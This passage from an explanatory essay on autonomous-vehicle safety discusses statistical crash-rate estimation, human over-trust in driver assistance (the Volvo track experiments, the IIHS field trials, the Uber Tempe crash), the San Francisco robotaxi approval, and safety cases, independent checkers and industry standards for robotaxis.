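where the weight $Z$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the city accumulates miles. In another preprint by the same author, Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes of all severities between June 2025 and April 2026. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles against a fleet average of 5.59, but with few miles its weight was only 0.12, so its estimate came out at 6.12.

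Jang then left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Simple pooling had a total log-likelihood (a score for predictions, better when closer to zero) of −133, while a model that allowed cities to differ scored −28. More elaborate models that gave more weight to cities with similar streets did no better. Jang calculated that it would take data from about twelve cities to tell whether similarity helps.

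The case against pooling is probably weaker than those scores suggest. Jang had no monthly mileage for each city and estimated it by dividing the fleet's miles according to each city's share of the past total. That gave Los Angeles about 26 million miles and Austin 7 million over eleven months. Waymo's own totals imply that its cars drove about 29 million miles in Los Angeles and 10 million in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone. Some of the apparent difference between cities must therefore come from errors in the estimated mileage.

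The forecasts for cities without a record are very uncertain. Jang's 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The middle forecasts, all near 1, are well below the 2.9 recorded in the best existing city, probably because they leave out the effect of the software version that most of the cars run. An insurer can handle this uncertainty by charging more at first and adjusting the price as claims arrive, but the forecasts are little help to a regulator who must decide before the cars start driving, because the ranges include both excellent and terrible results.

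### Giving old evidence partial credit

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) presents a method for giving the old record some credit without assuming that it applies in full. The method extends conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues had adapted in 2020 for new software and for easier surroundings.

The example in the new paper is a car that keeps the same software in the same city while winter turns to summer. Let $X_A$ be the chance that it fails in a scenario drawn from winter driving, and $X_B$ the chance in summer. The method depends on a belief that the new setting is no worse than the old one, which the assessor holds with a stated confidence $\phi$:

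$$\Pr(X_B \le X_A) = \phi.$$

In the example, $\phi$ is 90%, on the grounds that difficult scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor also starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The goal is to be confident that the car's summer failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. After some number of failure-free scenarios in each season, the method searches every combination of beliefs about the two failure rates that fits these assumptions, and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the car meets the goal.

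One thousand clean winter scenarios counted for about as much as 120 clean summer ones. They counted for so little because of the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. A cautious assessor has to consider that the car may be nearly perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer, and no number of clean winter drives is evidence against that. Further winter evidence therefore adds less and less, and only summer driving can remove the remaining doubt.

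The figure of 120 is best read as an illustration, because it depends on the chosen beliefs and the paper omits the proof. It is also hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. According to the paper, if an assessor already has 200 clean summer scenarios, 1,000 winter ones raise confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. In the worst case the method considers, 120 more summer scenarios would raise confidence from 84.4% to only about 86%.

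To judge whether better weather will make a self-driving car safer, an assessor needs to know which scenarios are difficult for that car. The judgment is easy for a human driver, because everyone knows that rain and darkness make driving harder for people. But low sun may trouble the car's cameras more than rain does, so a fall in the share of scenarios that people find difficult is only indirect evidence that the car will fail less often. A developer could argue that the method gives the car's record too little credit, since a car with the same software on the same streets surely keeps most of its ability when the weather improves. A better model of machine error would justify giving more credit, through a higher value of the confidence $\phi$.

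Most changes that companies want to make are also less favourable than the one in the example. When a fleet moves from city streets to freeways, or from Phoenix to a city with snow, an assessor has no good reason to think the new setting is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The same formula could handle them, but someone would have to justify believing that the new version is no worse than the old one. Waymo presumably believed this about the release that caused the school-bus violations.

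### What the record establishes without a model of error

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets where the cars have driven. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, but it remains large after each of the corrections above, and IIHS also found a large reduction using its own method. This conclusion comes from counting crashes, so it doesn't depend on knowing why the cars fail.

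The count also limits how much harm unknown failures could have been causing. The fleet had only three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles, which would be unlikely if its true average were worse than about one per 31 million miles. That rate covers all such crashes, including those caused by other drivers. Human drivers in the same places would have had one about every 4.7 million miles. The limit would be looser if a shared fault could injure people in several crashes at once.

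Waymo now publishes its miles by area and a list of its crashes, some of the detail that London and Danks wanted, so outsiders can check which streets the record covers. The past injury rate is a reasonable forecast for next month's driving on those streets if the software has changed only modestly. It becomes less reliable as the software and the streets change, and there is not yet a published rate for freeways.

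## Why does early good performance lead people to trust too much?

Almost everyone judges self-driving cars on far less experience than Waymo's record of 271 million miles, such as a month with a new car, a few robotaxi rides, or a neighbour's account of theirs. Such experience can lead to over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its actual reliability warrants, in three ways. Most users never see a rare failure, people judge a machine's wider abilities as they would judge a person's, and people supervising a machine tend to watch it less closely when nothing goes wrong. The evidence on supervision comes mostly from cars with driver assistance and test vehicles with a safety driver, because a robotaxi passenger has nothing to supervise.

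### What one user sees

Suppose a driver has to rescue a car from a mistake once every 5,000 miles on average. The chance that a new owner sees no such mistake in the first 500 miles is

$$e^{-500/5000} = e^{-0.1} \approx 90\%.$$

If a car fails on average once every 5,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has a 9% chance of seeing no failures in the first year. By the usual 95% standard, 500 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates worse than about one per 170 miles, but few people would guess that the rate could still be that high after several weeks of smooth driving.

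Asking other owners helps less than one might expect. If ten of them have each driven 500 miles, there is a 37% chance that none has seen a failure. Among 1,000 owners of identical cars, about 905 will have driven 500 miles without a failure, and about 95 will have seen at least one. The 905 have more reason to relax, although their cars are just as likely to fail in the next mile. If some of the 95 then stop using the system, the people who still use and recommend it will increasingly be those who happened not to see a failure.

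Users also count only the failures they notice, and people can miss many, as the school-bus violations in Austin showed.

All these people could be describing their experience accurately. They are mistaken only if they treat it as evidence about failures that were unlikely to occur in so few miles.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

A second source of over-trust is that people infer broader competence from success at one task. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, described this in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, we assume she can also explain how to pay for the bus. If someone says a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby could play. Brooks argued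 that people make the same inference about a machine that labels the photo correctly, though the image-labelling programs of the time contained no knowledge of babies or parks.

Brooks's main claim was about observers, who see a machine do a task and assume it can do everything a person doing the task could do. The claim doesn't depend on his Frisbee questions, which current AI models can answer easily. In a later post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he called observers' estimates of a machine's abilities "wildly overinflated" in most cases. He gave examples but no measurements.

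Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer one question changes people's expectations of how it will answer another. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics, moral philosophy and logic puzzles.

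For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the second correctly. For example, most people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it correctly answer a question about a television comedy. The changes that did occur were regular enough that a small program trained on the judgements could predict, from the text of two questions, whether an answer to one would change people's expectations about the other. Given one pair in which people's beliefs had changed and one in which they had not, the program rated the first as more likely to show a change about 81% of the time.

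Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. They scored each model by

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is a person's estimated confidence that it will, and $\alpha$ is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A person with these priorities would use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best average score, at 0.569. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, at 0.392.

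An example in the paper shows how a more capable model can do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user then sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of its problems wrong.

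The reversal in the experiment is less convincing than the example. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain part of it. That comparison also used the program in place of real people, and nobody decided whether to use or reject a model. Newer models have since replaced all eight. The survey supports the simpler claim that people extend their confidence from one task to another in predictable ways, and that a machine's abilities need not follow the same pattern.

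Someone whose robotaxi gets neatly past double-parked vans and cyclists will probably assume that it can also obey a police officer, because any person who drove that well could. The cases in Waymo's recalls are the kind in which this reasoning would mislead a passenger. Hidden human help can make the software seem even more capable, because a passenger who doesn't know about it will credit the software with a remote worker's judgement. Brooks claims, without citing a source, that remote workers for both of San Francisco's large robotaxi fleets helped cars out of trouble every couple of minutes.

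### Attention when nothing goes wrong

A human supervisor could in principle make up for both of these mistakes by watching the road and taking over when necessary. In the best-known test of whether people do this, Volvo researchers ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a track near Gothenburg (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). A later study reviewed the recordings of the 76 drivers who had met an obstacle that the car would not avoid (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

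1. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car at all times, explained its limitations, and gave examples of hazards it could not handle, including objects in the lane.
2. Each driver then sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, while a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. For 30 minutes it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder.
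3. The car in front suddenly left the lane and uncovered a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

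All 21 drivers who crashed also said they had trusted the car highly to handle the situation. They were nearly half of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, while none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some who had just watched the car hit a bag may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't intervened. But the recordings offer some independent support. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and those with low trust 1.9 seconds before. Most of the drivers who crashed had also looked at the road less during the preceding half hour.

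The experiment does not show that the 30 good minutes caused the trust, because no comparison group met the obstacle after two minutes or after a drive with several mistakes. People may also feel safer on a test track with a researcher in the back seat. The experiment does show that a driver who expects the car to brake can look straight at an obstacle and wait, so a supervisor must watch the road and also realise when the car is about to fail.

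In a trial led by Ian Reagan of IIHS, ten volunteers drove a Volvo with driver assistance on public roads for a month (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). At first they were about as attentive with the system on as with it off. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to be handling electronics or have both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) reported that drivers became 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel over 30 days, but Reagan's quoted comparison was with driving manually.

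*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second fortnight. The third was distracted from the beginning, and IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that its drivers were distracted during more than 30% of their driving with the system on throughout. Driving with no hands on the wheel remained rare, at 0.1% to 0.7% of all the motorway driving in the three groups, so even a twelvefold increase can add little time.

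These drivers chose when to switch the system on, and some may have done it to eat or use a phone, so the comparison can't show how much of the distraction the system caused. A driving simulator removes that choice. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising a hands-off system began to react to hazards later than people driving manually, and came closer to hitting them.

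Some owners describe their own loss of attention. Drivers using Tesla's driver assistance nudge the steering wheel to show the car they are still there. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user recalled forgetting to do this while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeped and then handed back control.

### The Uber crash

Paid supervisors can lose attention too. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running Uber's experimental automated driving system, with one safety driver whose job was to watch the road and intervene.

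According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it never identified that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

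The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. They also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about what they called automation complacency. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers, but its managers had also stopped looking closely and rarely checked the recordings.

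This crash shows that a test programme can lose its main protection, the safety driver's attention, without anyone noticing. As long as the car makes no serious mistake, a trip ends the same way whether or not the driver is paying attention. One crash can't establish how often safety drivers lose attention, and this driver was unusually distracted.

### The supervision paradox

If people watch a good system less closely than a bad one, an improvement to the system can make driving more dangerous. Let $f$ be the number of failures per mile that need a human response and $m$ the share of them that the supervisor misses. If every missed failure causes a crash, the crash rate is

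$$C = f \times m.$$

Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles. Its driver has learned to be wary and misses only 1% of the failures, so there is one crash every 100,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software, and the car fails only once every 10,000 miles. The driver relaxes and misses 20% of the failures, so there is now one crash every 50,000 miles, twice the earlier rate.

The owner is unlikely to notice that the second car is more dangerous. In a year of 12,000 miles, the first car frightens its driver about 12 times and the second about once. The chance of a crash in that year is 11% for the first car and 21% for the second, so most owners of either car will have no crash, and the second will seem much better.

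The danger doesn't last forever, because a supervisor can't miss more than all the failures.

| Miles between failures | Share missed | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

In this example, any car that fails less than once every 100,000 miles is safer than the first car, even if its driver is asleep. The most dangerous cars are reliable enough that people stop watching them but still fail too often to be left unwatched.

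These numbers are invented, and the paradox depends on how quickly the missed share rises. If failures become ten times rarer, the crash rate rises only if the supervisor misses a share of them more than ten times as large as before. The Gothenburg result makes 20% look plausible for a sudden obstacle after a good drive, since 28% of drivers failed to avoid theirs after at most 22 miles. But the experiment covered only one level of reliability, so it did not measure how the missed share changes as a system improves. Many failures also give a driver more than three seconds to respond.

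In 2013, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways while the employees supervised. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had caught the employees napping, putting on make-up and looking at their phones. Because of this, the company gave up on the supervised product and worked on cars that would need no supervisor. This removes the paradox for the passenger, but the developer still has to test the car, usually with a safety driver, while its performance is in the dangerous middle of the table.

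### San Francisco, August 2023

Institutions can also rely on a short record of good performance. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any time of day. The city's fire department had objected after recording dozens of times robotaxis got in the way of its crews.

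Problems began within days of the vote. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, describes some of them. About ten cars lost contact with their control centre and stopped in a busy street, and another drove into wet concrete. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 24 October, 75 days after the vote, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits over the crash in which one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

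Marcus called the approval a miscalculated bet by bureaucrats and blamed them for ignoring unusual situations, which the cars had never learned to handle. The commission had less evidence than the cars' mileage suggested. Cruise had driven a few million driverless miles without killing anyone. At the national rate, human drivers would have about a 95% chance of covering five million miles without a death, so the clean record was almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The miles were better evidence about minor collisions, but doing well in ordinary traffic was weak evidence about fire scenes, where the fire department was reporting failures.

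The commissioners may not have been over-confident, though. John Reynolds voted for the approval because he believed in the cars' potential to make roads safer, but he acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare them with human drivers. The commission approved Waymo in the same vote, and Waymo's later record on injuries has been good, so Cruise's record alone doesn't show that the vote was reckless. A fairer criticism is that the commission let both companies operate across the whole city at once when it had little evidence to tell them apart.

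### When people trust too little

Surveys suggest that the general public trusts self-driving cars too little. The American motoring organisation AAA reported in early 2025 that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and only 13% would trust one. Some of that fear is probably excessive, given how few people Waymo's cars have injured compared with human drivers.

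Visible failures can also destroy trust quickly. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that opinion in San Francisco had turned against robotaxis because people saw so many problems there, including a traffic jam around 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection, though she cited no survey. In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to rely on it than people who had not seen it work, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. In the survey of language models, Vafa and colleagues estimated that a wrong answer changes people's expectations about another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right one.

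People are often right to react more strongly to failures than to successes, because one serious failure is much stronger evidence about a car than a short drive without problems. The mistake people made in the *Algorithm Aversion* studies was abandoning a program for a human forecaster who was worse.

Survey respondents can distrust self-driving cars while drivers trust their own systems too much, because the two groups mostly have different experience. Many of AAA's respondents have never been in a self-driving car, while the drivers in the IIHS trials had used their systems for weeks. Fear among people who avoid the cars doesn't keep an owner alert after a month of good driving.

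People can adjust their trust well when they can tell where a system will fail. DeGuzman (2019) had 16 drivers learn to recognise some of an automated car's failures, and recorded where they looked in the 30 seconds before each failure. When a failure was predictable, drivers changed how they watched the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when it was not. The sample was small, and people in an experiment expect something to happen, but the result suggests that drivers don't always become complacent.

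### Remedies that researchers have tried

Telling people about a system's limits does not seem to be enough. More than a quarter of the drivers in Gothenburg crashed despite having received instructions or classroom training. Requiring them to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with that rule crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it, and Pipkorn and colleagues found no significant difference in how early the two groups steered. They point out that holding the wheel might still help with other failures, such as the car suddenly steering the wrong way. In an earlier experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel, and more of them responded successfully when the car drifted out of its lane.

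Reminders to hold the wheel can change drivers' behaviour without keeping their eyes on the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to driver assistance as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. If the car detected no hand on the wheel, it flashed a message, then beeped once, then twice, and finally slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip. Over 1,233 trips, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders and were locked out 16 times. As the month went on, they responded to reminders faster and had fewer lockouts, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

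Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car reminded them to pay attention. The reminders came about three times per trip and followed a regular sequence, so drivers could learn it quickly. They had far fewer chances to learn when Autopilot would make a mistake. Mueller and colleagues reasonably see the result as proof that strong safeguards can shape behaviour, but a driver who responds promptly to every reminder may still be looking at a phone when the car fails. The study had no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show whether the reminders reduced distraction overall.

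Driver training may affect trust before the first drive. In the Volvo trials, researchers told the first two groups mainly about the system's limits and the third group mainly about its benefits. The third group was the most distracted, but it also had newer software and different commuting habits, so the training may not be the reason.

A manufacturer could deal with the sampling problem by showing each owner the record of the whole fleet. If a failure occurs once every 5,000 miles, a thousand owners who have each driven 500 miles will together have seen about 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate. None of the experiments above tested whether displaying this rate on the dashboard would keep drivers watching the road. Owners would also not learn from it which situations to watch for.

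Warning drivers about particular situations looks more promising, given how DeGuzman's drivers responded to failures they could predict. But a manufacturer can give such warnings only if it knows where its system will fail, which requires at least a partial model of error. For failures that nobody can predict, Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either build a car that does not rely on its driver, or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and the driver must remain active. Most drivers in the Gothenburg experiment avoided the obstacle, but a manufacturer that relies on supervision for safety has to plan for drivers who don't.

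## What can a safety case add to test results?

A robotaxi has no supervising driver to catch the mistakes that testing missed, so its developer needs other reasons to believe that those mistakes will be rare or harmless. Developers set out these reasons in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses that collecting test reports is not enough, because somebody also has to show how each one bears on the remaining risk.

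### A small safety case for one hazard

A developer might claim that a robotaxi in its approved city will stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, and wait until the lights go off, in all but one of every 10,000 encounters. That figure is invented, and a real developer would have to defend its choice, perhaps by comparing it with how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. The claim depends on several smaller ones.

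| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the bus and its signals in time to stop | Recorded encounters; track tests with real buses | A school district buys buses with a different light pattern |
| Once stopped, the car stays until the signals go off | Simulated waits in varied traffic | Another driving rule tells the car to move |
| Remote workers do not release the car too early | Past answers checked against video | The worker misreads a poor image |
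| New software keeps all of this true | The same tests, repeated before each release | The tests end as soon as the car stops |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. The developer has to answer each one with evidence or admit it as a limitation.

Splitting up the claim can make it much cheaper to test. Let $p_{\text{see}}$ be the chance per encounter that the car misses the signals, $p_{\text{stay}}$ the chance that it moves off too early by itself, and $p_{\text{remote}}$ the chance that a remote worker wrongly releases it. Then

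$$P(\text{passes the bus}) \le p_{\text{see}} + p_{\text{stay}} + p_{\text{remote}} + p_{\text{other}},$$

whether or not the failures are related. Suppose the developer allows each term a quarter of the total, or one failure in 40,000 encounters. If cars ask a remote worker for help in one encounter out of 50, the workers can afford one wrong release in every 800 answers. About 2,400 correct answers, sampled at random, would support that at 95% confidence. Testers who could only watch whole encounters would need about 30,000 without a failure to support the overall claim.

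The developer has to list the failures it expects because the last term, $p_{\text{other}}$, covers every way of passing the bus that nobody has listed. A developer that puts this term at one in 40,000 is claiming that its list is nearly complete. In the summer of 2025, the term would have included a Waymo car moving off to avoid blocking the bus, unless someone had thought of that failure. The blocking feature was already in the software, so a reviewer checking the sub-claim about staying stopped might have found the failure by listing every rule that can move a stopped car, though it is much easier to think of doing that after the event.

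The same difficulty returned after Waymo updated its software in November 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* quotes the company's claim that December that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". The next month, a remote worker wrongly told a waiting car that a bus's signals were off. Another vehicle had passed the bus between the car's request and the worker's answer, according to the NTSB. Even a good safety case would not have covered the worker's mistake if it addressed only the software.

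A developer unsure that its list of possible failures is complete can test whole encounters, where unlisted failures count like any others, but this takes more tests. Or it can argue that something will prevent or contain a failure whatever the cause.

### Substitutes for a model of error

Koopman proposed rigorous engineering as a machine's counterpart to a 16-year-old's maturity. Rigour helps if failures come mainly from careless work. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) gives the example of engineers who train a system on the data reserved for validating its safety, which makes the validation worthless. A disciplined team can prevent that mistake but could still have produced the school-bus fault, which was triggered by an improvement to the software's predictions. Engineers normally trace each test back to a design decision, but Koopman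 and Wagner point out that a learned system has no human-readable design.

In hazard analysis, engineers list what could hurt someone and work through the steps that lead to that harm. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes this chain in Waymo's approach. Something in the scene triggers a hazardous behaviour, the situation exposes somebody to it, and nobody avoids the harm. Engineers can break the chain without knowing every trigger. For example, a car that never exceeds walking pace beside a stopped bus is less likely to kill a child, whatever made it move. But engineers can map the chain only for known hazards, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledge.

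A limit on operating conditions can prevent failures even when no one knows their cause. If Waymo had agreed to keep its cars off Austin's streets while children were getting on and off school buses, neither the software fault nor the remote worker could have sent a car past a stopped bus, though the company would have lost business at busy times of day. Such limits assume that failures occur only in conditions people can name in advance. They also assume that the car can detect when it has left its approved conditions, an ability Koopman and Wagner list among the main sources of uncertainty. Even detecting the condition is not enough, as Waymo's recall report to NHTSA on flooded lanes showed.

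Developers can also add an independent checker, such as the monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied, which can veto what the main driving software (the "doer") proposes. The checker evaluates the doer's intermediate and final outputs, and a selector then sends approved commands to the car or switches to a fallback that brings it to a safe stop. Checking can be much simpler than driving. For example, the checker can refuse every path that moves the car forward while a school bus's stop arm is out, without a theory of why the doer might propose one. That rule would probably have prevented many of the violations in autumn 2025, when cars stopped for the bus and then drove on.

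A checker helps only if it recognises dangers that the doer misses. Suppose the doer would wrongly pass one bus in 1,000, and the checker misses one in 100 of the doer's mistakes. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the doer's mistakes, the car wrongly passes one bus in 100,000. But if half of the doer's mistakes happen because low sun hides the lights from both programs, the car wrongly passes about one in 2,000.

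The checker can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it will stop the car about every 17 minutes. Its designers will then be tempted to make it less strict, which would make it miss more real dangers. The fallback has to be safe too, and a sudden stop on a freeway may not be.

Finally, developers can watch for signs that an assumption in the safety case does not hold. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls these measures safety performance indicators. A fleet might count how often its cars move within 20 metres of a bus whose stop arm is out. Koopman and Wagner want such counts to include near misses, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt if they are much more common than crashes. An indicator works only if failures leave signs that the company can see. If a car wrongly classifies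 the bus's lights as off, it will record a correct departure and the count will stay at zero. Austin's stop-arm cameras were a better check because they did not depend on the cars' perception.

### What the standards ask for

Several standards tell developers which kinds of failure their arguments should cover.

| Standard | Current edition | Main concern | Example with a school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
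| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | A loose connector cuts off a camera |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Functions that are inadequate though nothing is broken | Low sun washes out the red lights |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Machine learning and other AI components | The training images omit one district's buses |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The whole safety argument | Nobody has considered a remote worker's mistake |
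| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design, testing and operation of Level 3 and 4 systems | An update reaches the fleet without new bus tests |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. The combined rating sets how rigorous the development work must be. Brakes and steering fit this method well because engineers know how they malfunction. Rating whether people could avoid the harm is harder when the car has no driver, and Favarò and colleagues say that engineers are still discussing how much to count the automated car's own ability to avoid it.

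Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to keep looking for situations where a function is inadequate, fix what they find and look again. Koopman and Wagner warn that a heavy tail of rare situations could make this too expensive. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both older standards to parts that rely on AI and offers guidance on building a convincing argument for their safety. But an assessor cannot use it to determine which untested situations a trained network will handle.

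UL 4600 leaves developers considerable freedom. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that a draft of the standard specified which claims to support but not how to test them. Under that draft, a manufacturer claiming that a car perceives its surroundings well enough had to report at least how often the system missed real objects and how often it detected objects that weren't there. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard defines a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the case also decides what "safe" means. The standard's long lists of prompts partly make up for this by making it harder to overlook unusual situations that other engineers have already thought of. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards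 & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

The newest of the five documents is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025), which replaced a technical report from 2020. It brings together the safety case, criteria for acceptable risk, monitoring on the road and the management of later changes, with an annex on AI. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, presumably including the vehicles that now carry most robotaxi passengers. ISO had marked it for revision by December 2025.

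### What developers have published

Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, has published an outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, it stays safe when something fails, it stays safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company corrects the safety problems it identifies, and the company itself is trustworthy. The outline lists what Aurora has to show but does not include the evidence.

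Waymo has explained its reasoning in more detail. Favarò and colleagues take "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top goal and divide hazards into three groups. Some come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot. Others come from how it drives, such as getting too close to a cyclist, and the rest from the surrounding service, such as an intruder getting into a car. For hazards in driving, they ask five questions about each test method:

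1. How severe are the outcomes it covers?
2. Does it cover conflicts that the car starts, or those that others start?
3. Does it test obedience to traffic law, avoidance of conflicts, or avoidance of collisions?
4. Is the car working normally or with a fault?
5. Does it judge single events or averages?

A safety case can set out which hazards each test method covers. One programme compares Waymo's software with a model of a human driver in situations that could end in a collision, but it covers only conflicts that somebody else starts while the car is working normally. A robotaxi that drives past a school bus has started the conflict itself, so even perfect results from this programme wouldn't show whether the car handles that hazard safely. Writing down what each method covers lets Waymo see that it needs another method for the school bus, a need that a good overall test score might have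 hidden.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also assumes engineers can identify a "sufficiently exhaustive" list of hazards, and a small $p_{\text{other}}$ depends on this assumption. They call their publication "a methods paper, not a results paper", so readers can judge the design of Waymo's argument but not whether the evidence supports it.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner doubt that any developer can have conclusive evidence of safety before its cars carry the public. A common goal is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the cars cause less harm than human drivers would. But developers can confirm this only by deploying at scale, and they need some confidence in it before they deploy. Koopman and Wagner propose a "positive trust balance", under which a developer may deploy with a reasonable but uncertain expectation of safety if it commits to reducing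 the uncertainty afterwards. The expectation must be based on rigorous engineering, as much testing as is feasible, feedback from the road and a strong safety culture.

They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a developer that builds its simulations from 100 million miles of recorded driving. An event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in those recordings. If there are 50 kinds of such event, about 18 will be missing, and the car will meet one of the missing kinds about once every 5.4 million miles. If it fails fatally in even a few of them, the developer's estimate of its death rate will be far too low, even though the car passed every test.

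The public is asked to accept a car that is probably safer than human drivers but could be more dangerous. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that a car kills half as often as human drivers and 10% likely that it kills three times as often. The expected death rate is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75 of the human rate. But if the car does kill three times as often, a fleet driving two million miles a week will take about 15 weeks, on average, to kill someone. Koopman and Wagner therefore reject waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate and want developers to respond to every incident and near miss. They also reject the argument that initial standards can be low because later updates will fix the faults.

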